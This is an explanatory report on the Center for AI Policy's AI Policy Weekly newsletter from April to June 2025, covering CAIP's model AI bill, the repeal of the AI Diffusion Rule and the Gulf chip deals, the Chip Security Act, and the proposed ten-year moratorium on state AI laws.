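# The Center for AI Policy's AI Policy Weekly, April to June 2025

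## The Center for AI Policy and how its newsletter worked

AI Policy Weekly was a free newsletter on artificial intelligence for people who work on federal policy in Washington. Its publisher, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), was a small nonprofit that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety law from 2023 until mid-2025, when it closed for lack of money. During the newsletter's last months, April to June 2025, the Trump administration repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. In the same period, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and the Commerce Department renamed its office for testing advanced AI models from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

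### A small group with an ambitious bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in 2023 with Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Green-Lowe later became executive director and held that post in the group's final spring. When CAIP introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, it described its aim as building a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. It argued that to prevent a catastrophe, governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, which they could do only if they had already secured the computing hardware, understood the risks and prepared to shut projects down. CAIP said it was telling policymakers openly that extinction risk was its motive. It also said that, unlike groups that were developing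 ideas and gathering influence for later use, it would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately.

The text was model legislation, a complete draft bill that an advocacy group writes and offers to lawmakers. CAIP's original proposal called for a federal authority to monitor hardware, license advanced systems and, in a clear emergency, shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). It also made developers strictly liable for extreme harms, meaning they would have to pay for damage even if nobody could prove carelessness. A new version, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in April 2024, and the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) described it as "sweeping." The last version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, came out on April 29, 2025.

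According to the Center for AI Policy's (2025) announcement, the act would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training or that built narrow AI with limited applications. Any other developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophic outcome. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards. The developer could deploy its system only with a permit from the office.

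The rest of the act addressed dangers not covered by deployment permits. AI data centers would have to meet minimum standards of physical security and cybersecurity, and run know-your-customer checks to verify who was using their computing power. A team of government experts would track AI trends and report to federal agencies. The act would also define a standard of care for developer liability. In an emergency, the government could intervene under set procedures, which included compensation for innocent parties.

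CAIP's short summaries of the last two versions, in its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and *Model Legislation* (2025), list the same five parts in the same order. They differ only in that the 2025 summary bases permits on "independent private audits." The move from strict liability to a standard of care, a term from negligence law, also suggests a softer rule than the one CAIP started with.

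Green-Lowe defended the act by arguing that current law lets a private company deploy any AI model, however dangerous to the public, and that nobody should bet the world's future on every developer always behaving responsibly. That is a good argument for some outside check, but not necessarily for a permit rather than, for instance, liability alone. The bill had critics well before 2025, including Neil Chilson. In a July 2024 letter to the libertarian magazine *Reason*, CAIP called his attack on the earlier version "deeply misleading." The letter is included in the Center for AI Policy's *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership*.

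CAIP knew its draft went well beyond anything Congress was likely to pass. *Model Legislation*, its guide for congressional offices, called the act "relatively ambitious" by the standards of mid-2025 and, in the same sentence, something like the minimum that humanity needed for "a reasonable shot at survival." CAIP invited offices to split off a small portion of the act and did not mind who got the credit. The press release was milder, with Green-Lowe describing a "balanced framework" and insisting that CAIP was not trying to stop AI progress. This was a clear shift from the stop button of 2023, although the bill still included the emergency powers.

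For offices that found the whole act too much, CAIP had a 2025 Action Plan of three "bite-sized" measures: whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and frontier model planning. *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* argued for whistleblower protection on the grounds that whistleblowers in meat safety, aviation and securities had legal protection, while AI workers had none specific to their field. CAIP wanted Congress to protect employees who report that a company has broken the law, failed to keep its public safety commitments or created a model that might cause critical harm. For cybersecurity, it cited breaches AI companies had already suffered. Its July 2024 plan had asked for much the same, with emergency preparedness as the third item.

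A bill similar to the auditing and emergency parts of the act reached Congress after CAIP had closed. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte put forward the Frontier Act in July 2026. Under it the government could halt the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), each very large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed independent verifier, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk for a possible emergency order. These verifiers would assess a company continuously, whereas CAIP's draft required auditors to approve a system before its release. The similarity is not evidence that the sponsors drew on CAIP's draft.

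Day to day, CAIP mostly published op-eds and research reports, sent comments to federal agencies, and held briefings on Capitol Hill. It once sponsored a mobile billboard. In 2024 it campaigned for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and that November it asked Congress to formally authorize the AI Safety Institute and give it more resources. CAIP had taken positions on state AI law and the institute before federal policymakers took up either issue in 2025.

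### Three stories, CAIP's news and a quotation

Kraus was the newsletter's main author. The contributor page *Jakub Kraus* at Lawfare, a law and security publication where Kraus later worked, also lists the CAIP podcast among Kraus's former duties. Because Kraus had been one of CAIP's first officers, the newsletter never had a reporter who was independent of the campaign.

In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the farewell issue, Kraus wrote that the newsletter started in December 2023 and was first called "3-Shot Learning." The name is presumably a pun on few-shot learning, in which an AI model learns a task from a handful of examples. By 2025 every ordinary issue opened with a promise of three important developments in AI, "curated specifically for U.S. AI policy professionals." A "CAIP News" section followed the three stories, then a quotation of the week, then Kraus's email address with a request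 for feedback, story ideas and music recommendations.

Reletter's *AI Policy Weekly*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, records 78 posts and gives the opening lines of the last five. We can date these issues to within a few days from the events they mention. Issue 74 led with the Trump administration's "skinny budget," a short outline of its spending plans, which Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) covered on May 2. Issue 75 led with a US Copyright Office report on AI training, released on May 9 according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. In issue 76, Kraus wrote that Google's developer conference was happening "this week" and mentioned a CAIP panel on Tuesday, May 20.

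| Post | Approximate date (2025) | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 74 | Week of May 5 | Lead: the skinny budget. Second and third stories not found |
| Issue 75 | Week of May 12 | Lead: the Copyright Office report on AI training. Second and third stories not found |
| Issue 76 | Week of May 19 | Gulf chip deals; Google's I/O conference; the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Issue 77 | About the end of May | Farewell issue, with three retrospective sections in place of news |
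| 78th post | The month after issue 77 | A recommendation of another newsletter, *The Output* |

The April issues are missing. Counting back 76 weeks from the end of May 2025 gives mid-December 2023, so Kraus can hardly have skipped a week, and the April issues should be roughly numbers 69 to 73. Searches by number and by likely story found none of them. Without them, it is unclear how Kraus handled the release of CAIP's own model bill on April 29, which would have been a good test of how the newsletter separated news from promotion.

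Kraus did not keep the newsletter to catastrophic risk, CAIP's specialty. The two lead stories known only by their openings were about the budget outline and the copyright report. Axios reported that the outline cut climate programs and "low priority areas of science" but asked Congress to hold funding for AI and quantum technology at current levels. It also set aside another $122 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute, did less well. The copyright report covered licensing and when training an AI system on copyrighted works may count as fair use.

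### Issue 76

Issue 76 of the Center for AI Policy's newsletter is an example of the format. The first story covered the agreements on AI chips and data centers from President Trump's trip to the Gulf in mid-May. Kraus drew on Reuters, *The New York Times*, official announcements and the chip expert Lennart Heim, and noted that the repealed Diffusion Rule would have required high security standards for large chip deployments in the United Arab Emirates. The next paragraph reported the Commerce secretary's assurance that the new deal also had strong security guarantees. Kraus did not judge between the two or make a recommendation.

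Kraus devoted most of the second story to a list of 17 products and features from Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, with a line or so on each. They included Deep Think, a reasoning mode that improved the Gemini 2.5 Pro model at mathematics and coding; Jules, a coding agent; Veo 3, which turned text prompts into video with matching sound; and SynthID Detector, for checking whether content came from Google's models. He then described AlphaEvolve, a system Google had introduced several days before the conference. It writes and adapts computer code to solve scientific and engineering problems, and Google had already used it to run data centers more efficiently and to speed up the training of Gemini. Kraus called this a clear case of AI advances feeding further AI progress, and concluded that progress "is not slowing down." AlphaEvolve supports that conclusion much better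 than the 17 launches do, since a list of products from one conference can't show how the rate of progress has changed. The conclusion was also the premise of CAIP's whole campaign, which held that very powerful systems were only a few years away.

The third story concerned the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which CAIP wanted passed. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had introduced it with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, were introducing a companion bill in the House.

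The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting or otherwise retaliating against workers who lawfully report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law involving AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover employees, independent contractors and former workers, who could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or an appropriate official inside the company.

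The clause about danger matters more than the one about lawbreaking. If current law lets a company deploy any model, however dangerous, as Green-Lowe had complained a month earlier, a worker who may report only illegal acts will often have nothing to report. The words "substantial and specific" still leave room for dispute. An engineer with test results showing that a model helps people make a pathogen could probably meet the standard, while a colleague who thinks the company is moving too fast probably could not.

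A worker who suffers retaliation first files a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay, the worker can take the case to a federal jury trial. A worker who wins in court gets the job back, twice the lost wages, compensatory damages that include attorney's fees, and any other relief the court thinks appropriate. Employers cannot make workers sign these rights away.

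Kraus reported all this accurately and in the tone of a news summary, then ended the story with CAIP's view. In Grassley's press release, CAIP had endorsed the bill as "strong and effective" and urged Congress to advance it "without delay." Kraus disclosed the endorsement but left out that whistleblower protection had been in CAIP's action plans since July 2024. The story includes no critic of the bill and nothing on what it might cost employers. Kraus also didn't mention that the bill fell short of CAIP's own proposal, which would have protected workers who report that a company has broken its public safety commitments. Under the bill as Kraus described it, reporting a broken commitment would be protected only if the breach also violated federal law, exposed the technology to theft or left a serious danger unaddressed.

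The issue also openly promoted CAIP's own work under the heading "CAIP News," which advertised the May 20 panel on AI agents in the Rayburn House Office Building, a research report and an article by CAIP's Joe Kwon, and an old blog post by Green-Lowe. For the quotation of the week, Kraus picked Vice President JD Vance, who had told a podcast host of a fear that we might soon wake up in "a world where there is no cybersecurity." That was a shrewd choice for a group trying to persuade a Republican Congress. Kraus told Congress what to do in this issue only by quoting CAIP's endorsement. That changed in issue 77, when Kraus called directly for Congress to pass the bills CAIP had endorsed.

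The whistleblower bill was then on Kraus's list of bipartisan measures that had never passed. It had not become law by November 20, 2025, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, recommended that Congress strengthen protections for AI whistleblowers. Its status in 2026 is less clear, but if it is still pending, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

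Kraus's selection of stories was close to that of *AI Safety Newsletter #55*, published in the same weeks by the Center for AI Safety, a separate organization that wrote for readers with no technical background. Both covered the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, the Gulf chip sales and the whistleblower bill. *AI Safety Newsletter #55* also covered proposals to verify the location of exported AI chips and to prohibit states from regulating AI. Neither proposal appears in issue 76 of *AI Policy Weekly*, though Kraus may have covered either one a week earlier, in the part of issue 75 whose contents are unknown.

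## The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's last major attempt to control where companies could build large AI data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office, and gave exporters 120 days to comply. The Trump administration announced the repeal two days before that deadline, as Trump began a tour of the Gulf.

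### How the rule would have worked

Earlier rules already controlled exports of advanced chips to more than 40 countries, including China. The Diffusion Rule would have extended the license requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it country by country. It had three tiers, according to the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Eighteen close allies would have had unrestricted access, most other countries would have received limited shipments, and countries such as China and Russia would have received nothing. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter hostile to the rule, reports that the middle tier held more than 120 countries, each with a cap on the computing power it could import. Even American cloud companies would have faced limits on how much computing power they could place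 outside the allied countries.

A central part of the rule let data center operators in places such as Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur apply to become "validated end users," who could buy more chips than the ordinary limits allowed if they met security requirements. Some of these requirements had a later deadline of January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

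The rule also covered model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run a copy without paying to train it. The control applied to the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep them private, but not to openly published weights. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

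### The announcement of May 13

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the repeal on Tuesday, May 13. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) bears that date, and CSET also reported that the announcement came on a Tuesday. The Center for AI Safety dated the repeal to May 12, as did Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues (2025) in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rule remained formally in place after the announcement. BIS said it planned to publish a regulation formalizing the repeal, and in the meantime Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

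BIS said it was repealing the rule because the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." CSET thought the concern about foreign relations had played an important part, because Bloomberg reported on the same day that the administration was negotiating large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. American companies such as Nvidia and Oracle had also fought the rule.

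BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One concerned Chinese AI chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend line. It applied General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods that they know are connected with an export violation. Accounts differ on how strongly BIS worded this warning. The Center for AI Safety reported that using Ascend chips would violate US export controls, and CSET reported that it "likely" would, while BIS's release now mentions only "the risks." Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS posted an updated release on May 16. That update may explain the milder wording.

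Another document advised companies on how to prevent diversion, the resale or rerouting of chips to buyers who could not legally get them. The last was a policy statement on catch-all controls, which can require a license for any item if the exporter knows it will go to a prohibited user or be used for a prohibited purpose. BIS used the statement to warn companies about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. None of the three documents limited how many chips a country could buy.

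### What issue 76 told its readers

In issue 76 of the Center for AI Policy's newsletter, Kraus mentioned the repeal only briefly and focused on the Gulf. The administration had announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, enough power to run millions of top Nvidia chips, and construction had begun on a 1-gigawatt first phase. Days later, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster it would build with the Emirati company G42 and partners including Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank. Kraus guessed that the cluster and the first phase were the same data center.

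Kraus wrote, citing Reuters, that the administration might let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year, starting in 2025. In return, the UAE had promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had launched an AI company called Humain the day before Trump arrived. Humain planned to acquire several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The Saudi government had not yet signed a broader AI partnership with Washington.

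Kraus opened the story by saying that the announcements "will send" hundreds of thousands of chips to the Gulf. That was too confident, since Reuters had described a deal the administration might make and Humain a plan. Kraus also wrote that a replacement for the Diffusion Rule was "coming soon," although BIS had promised one only "in the future." Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) pointed out that BIS had not said when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

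The other two newsletters covered the repeal itself better. CSET explained the tiers, quoted BIS's reasons, listed the guidance documents and noted which older controls remained. The Center for AI Safety gave arguments for and against the chip sales. Kraus's largest number was 500,000 chips a year, and readers of issue 76 could easily have concluded that all of them were for Emirati buyers. The Center for AI Safety reported that G42 would get only 100,000 of them and that the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the UAE. It also reported that Humain's first delivery from Nvidia would be 18,000 chips, a small part of the total Kraus gave.

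Kraus did better on security. Of the three newsletters, only issue 76 mentioned the old rule's security standards. It also explained that the Biden administration had hesitated over Emirati projects because of China's influence in the region. A congressional aide would have learned what the repeal removed, but not BIS's reasons for it. Kraus may have covered those reasons in the missing part of issue 75, which came out the week of the announcement.

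### Was the repeal a good idea?

The commercial argument for repeal was that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to another supplier and build their data centers and software around its products. Gayed claims that the rule was already pushing allied governments toward suppliers outside the United States. However, China had not yet exported its own AI chips in May 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety, so the risk was mostly in the future. The guidance on Huawei chips also reduced that risk by warning foreign buyers against the most obvious alternative.

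The Gulf deals offered more immediate benefits. They could bring American AI companies investment that might otherwise have gone to China, and let those companies build where electricity was easier to get than on the strained US grid. It was also reasonable for a government that Washington regards as a partner to resent a cap that its neighbor did not face.

Some US officials objected that the sales would erode America's lead in computing power, which may soon help determine how powerful a state is. How much that matters depends on who controls the chips. If American companies run four-fifths of them, most of the capacity stays under American control, but it is on foreign soil and depends on a foreign government's goodwill. China could also obtain the chips or access to them. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the overall effect was hard to judge because the terms of the agreements were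 unclear.

That uncertainty is the best reason to criticize how the administration repealed the rule. BIS could have kept the security standards while raising the caps or moving friendly countries into the top tier. Instead it dropped the public standards and relied on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's assurance that the new deal had strong guarantees.

### The Chip Security Act

Caps and licenses govern a sale, but BIS has trouble finding out where a chip goes afterward. According to the Center for AI Safety, smugglers may have taken as many as 100,000 chips into China in 2024. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address this problem, and CAIP endorsed it. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes the original bill, which would have given exporters 180 days to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters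 would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if a chip went astray, showed signs of tampering or turned up somewhere other than its licensed location.

The most demanding method uses pings. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half that time. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the server can't tell ordinary network delay from distance. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in the right region but can't find one that has disappeared, although a chip that stops answering gives inspectors a reason to visit.

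The Center for AI Safety argues that the Act would let BIS approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and mass smuggling. Opponents say the tracking feature could itself become a weakness, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that it could compromise the systems the chips power. That is a serious objection to a badly designed mechanism, but a signed reply to a ping need not give anyone control over the chip.

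In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account from *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Still, CSET judged in May 2025 that location verification was possible, with limitations, citing research from three other institutes. It was less sure about enforcement and suggested that BIS might need more money to act on what it learned.

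Lawmakers have since loosened the bill. An August 2025 text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, company statements and pings. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The objection is sound, and a company's own statement would be even easier to fake. If the department chose the weakest option, the Act would add little to the paperwork exporters already file.

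The committee acted a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*, a bill history, lists the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. By July the Act was on course to be included in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. The Chip Security Act had not become law by mid-November 2026, when negotiators were still working on the defense bill and a final text was expected in December. Opponents wanted the chip measures left out, including Tiahrt (2026) in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Foster plans a stricter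 bill for 2027, which would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check of that license before the chip could connect.

### The formal repeal and the Gulf in late 2026

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing the repeal. The repeal abolished the country caps, the validated end user program for data centers and the controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The law firm adds that companies had been unsure since May 2025 which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts had restated earlier BIS guidance.

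The same regulation contains the closest thing to the promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule, but it is much narrower and mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another alert from Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A data center in a third country could therefore lawfully serve customers who could not have bought the chips themselves. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

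The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has a rating of about 16,000, so roughly 750 would reach the threshold. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

BIS also added license requirements for five countries where it sees a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Bloomberg had reported in May 2025 that new restrictions would focus on countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. That part of the plan was kept, but the idea of offering more chips in exchange for better security, worldwide and on published terms, was dropped.

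The United States loosened its chip export controls for the UAE in July 2026, when the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). The approved companies include G42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. The department cited the UAE's large investments in the United States and its help against Iran, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February.

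Most of the public figures are still plans or upper limits. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) gives the main figures for G42 and Humain. The figure for Qatar comes from *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (iFynx, 2026), a software company's blog post that relies on press accounts of terms from the Commerce Department.

| Date | Buyer | Chips | Kind of figure | Source |
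|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | Up to 500,000 a year | Reported terms of a deal | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000, apparently for each | US authorization | Hancock |
| November 2025 | Humain | 600,000 | Company's purchase plan | Hancock |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 | Deployment plan with Nvidia, starting in late 2026 | Hancock |
| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Reported ceiling | iFynx |

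None of these figures is a count of chips delivered. G42's 2025 authorization did not come until November and covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the company was supposed to receive under the May deal. American companies' purchases for their own data centers in the UAE would be additional. Qatar's ceiling is split much like the Emirati deal, with 100,000 chips for the national AI company, Qai, and 200,000 for data centers run by American companies. The security rules attached to Qatar's ceiling remain unpublished.

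## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal on July 1. Between those dates, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and rewrote its list of duties. Both decisions mattered to CAIP because it had campaigned for a state safety law in California and for more money for the institute.

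### What the House text would have stopped

Under the central sentence of the House text, published by the law firm Baker McKenzie, no state "or political subdivision thereof" could enforce a law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. The ban therefore extended to cities and counties. "Automated decision systems" is a broad category that can include software that scores job applicants. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classifies the measure as express preemption, in which Congress explicitly displaces state law by statute.

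The Kiowa County Press reported that the main exception covered state laws that removed legal obstacles to AI systems or made them easier to deploy and run. General laws, such as those against fraud, would also have survived if they treated AI like any other technology. A state could therefore have loosened its rules on AI but not tightened them. In California alone, the moratorium would have made more than 20 laws from the previous year unenforceable and threatened another 30 bills, according to The Markup (2025).

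### Why the moratorium was in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. A reconciliation bill, which deals with the budget, needs only a simple majority. Republicans were already using one for President Trump's main tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, so they added the moratorium to it.

The Byrd rule posed a difficulty for the moratorium because it lets senators strike provisions with no real budget effect from a reconciliation bill. A senator raises a point of order, and the presiding officer rules on it with advice from the Senate parliamentarian. The law blog Inside Global Tech (2025) explained that Republicans would need 60 votes, including at least seven from Democrats, to overturn a ruling against the moratorium.

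The House drafters paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. At the May 14 session, Representative Jay Obernolte argued that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" that spending. The argument was weak, because a state law against election deepfakes has almost no bearing on what the Commerce Department pays for software. Inside Global Tech warned that the parliamentarian could find any budget effect merely incidental. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures thought the text plainly broke the rule.

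The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it on May 22 (McDermott Will & Emery, *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*).

### The Senate rewrite and the 99–1 vote

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the measure to get it past the Byrd rule. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the rewrite turned the outright ban into a condition on federal grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). By the time of the vote, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, the condition applied to states that took money from a new $500 million fund. Attaching conditions to grants is an ordinary use of the budget, and the parliamentarian accepted Cruz's version. That version was weaker in principle than the House text, since a state could keep its AI laws by turning down the money.

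Cruz then had to find the votes. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the moratorium's opponents included members of both parties in both chambers, legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among the Republican senators who objected. Her state is home to Nashville's music industry, and its Elvis Act forbids using AI to mimic musicians' voices without their consent. Blackburn feared that the moratorium would block that law and state laws protecting children online.

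Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt certain state laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate in a speech quoted by IAPP, and added that the states had passed AI laws while Congress had not. Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for the failure of the compromise, which he said Trump had called "a terrific agreement."

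At about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium, lists Blackburn, Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins as the amendment's sponsors in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

The vote count makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own measure because the compromise had already collapsed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later argued that the moratorium failed because of how its drafters had shaped it to fit reconciliation, and that the near-unanimous vote was not a rejection of the idea of a ban. It cited Cruz's promise to bring the proposal back. That reading fits the events of the final weekend, when a shorter ban with exemptions nearly won over one of the proposal's leading critics.

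### The arguments

Supporters mostly argued that fifty sets of rules would be costly to follow. According to R Street, U.S. legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the great majority of them in the states. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told an IAPP event that companies had learned to manage differing state privacy laws because those laws shared basic concepts, but he doubted that state AI laws would have as much in common. Obernolte told the committee that "no one believes that AI should be unregulated" and that regulating it was Congress's job. On this view, a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* sets out this rationale. Outside Congress, the measure's advocates included the investor Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril.

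The count of 1,000 bills is weak evidence of the cost of compliance, because most bills never become law. California's 20-odd laws are better evidence. A company that sells one model nationwide has a reasonable complaint if states define the same terms differently.

Opponents replied that the moratorium would remove state protections without adding federal ones. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot maker over the death of her 14-year-old son, called it "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" in a letter to lawmakers quoted by PBS News. The state legislatures' association also argued that states let lawmakers try out policies before others copy them.

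The opponents had the stronger argument. Conflicting state rules are a reason for a single federal standard, but the moratorium didn't contain one. It would also have made a federal standard less likely. Companies facing a growing number of state laws have a reason to accept a federal law in exchange for relief from them, and the moratorium would have given them that relief without a federal law. Ten years was also a very long time to suspend state laws on a technology that CAIP expected to become extremely powerful within a few years.

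### CAIP's silence on the moratorium

CAIP's past positions suggest that it would have opposed the moratorium. *CAIP work*, a list of its publications, includes an October 2024 letter to the *Financial Times* arguing that states could not wait any longer to set AI safety rules. Two weeks before the letter, CAIP had condemned Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In March 2025 it ran an opinion piece titled "Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI." These positions show that CAIP preferred federal law but saw state law as a useful substitute while Congress did nothing. The moratorium would have removed that substitute by making laws like SB 1047 unenforceable until 2035.

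Even so, the list has no entry on the moratorium. CAIP kept publishing after the House vote and issued a research report on whistleblower protections on June 19, while the Senate was negotiating.

The moratorium is also absent from the newsletter's last two full issues. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #76* advertises a CAIP report dated May 22, so Kraus sent the issue out no earlier than the day the House passed the bill. The omission is striking because Kraus named both Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in committee, and Blackburn, who would later help defeat it, as sponsors of the whistleblower bill that CAIP had endorsed. CAIP may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally on that bill, but there is no direct evidence of this.

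Kraus's review in issue 77 of what Congress had done on AI since December 2023 also omits the moratorium. The omission is partly excusable because the review covered enacted laws and bipartisan bills, and the moratorium was neither. Still, a reader who relied on the review would have missed the most important AI measure in Congress that month. *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) put the moratorium first in its account of May. The Center for AI Safety, which had also covered it in May, reported the outcome in *AI Safety Newsletter #58*. Kraus may still have written about it in the missing part of issue 75, from the week of the committee session.

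### The institute before the renaming

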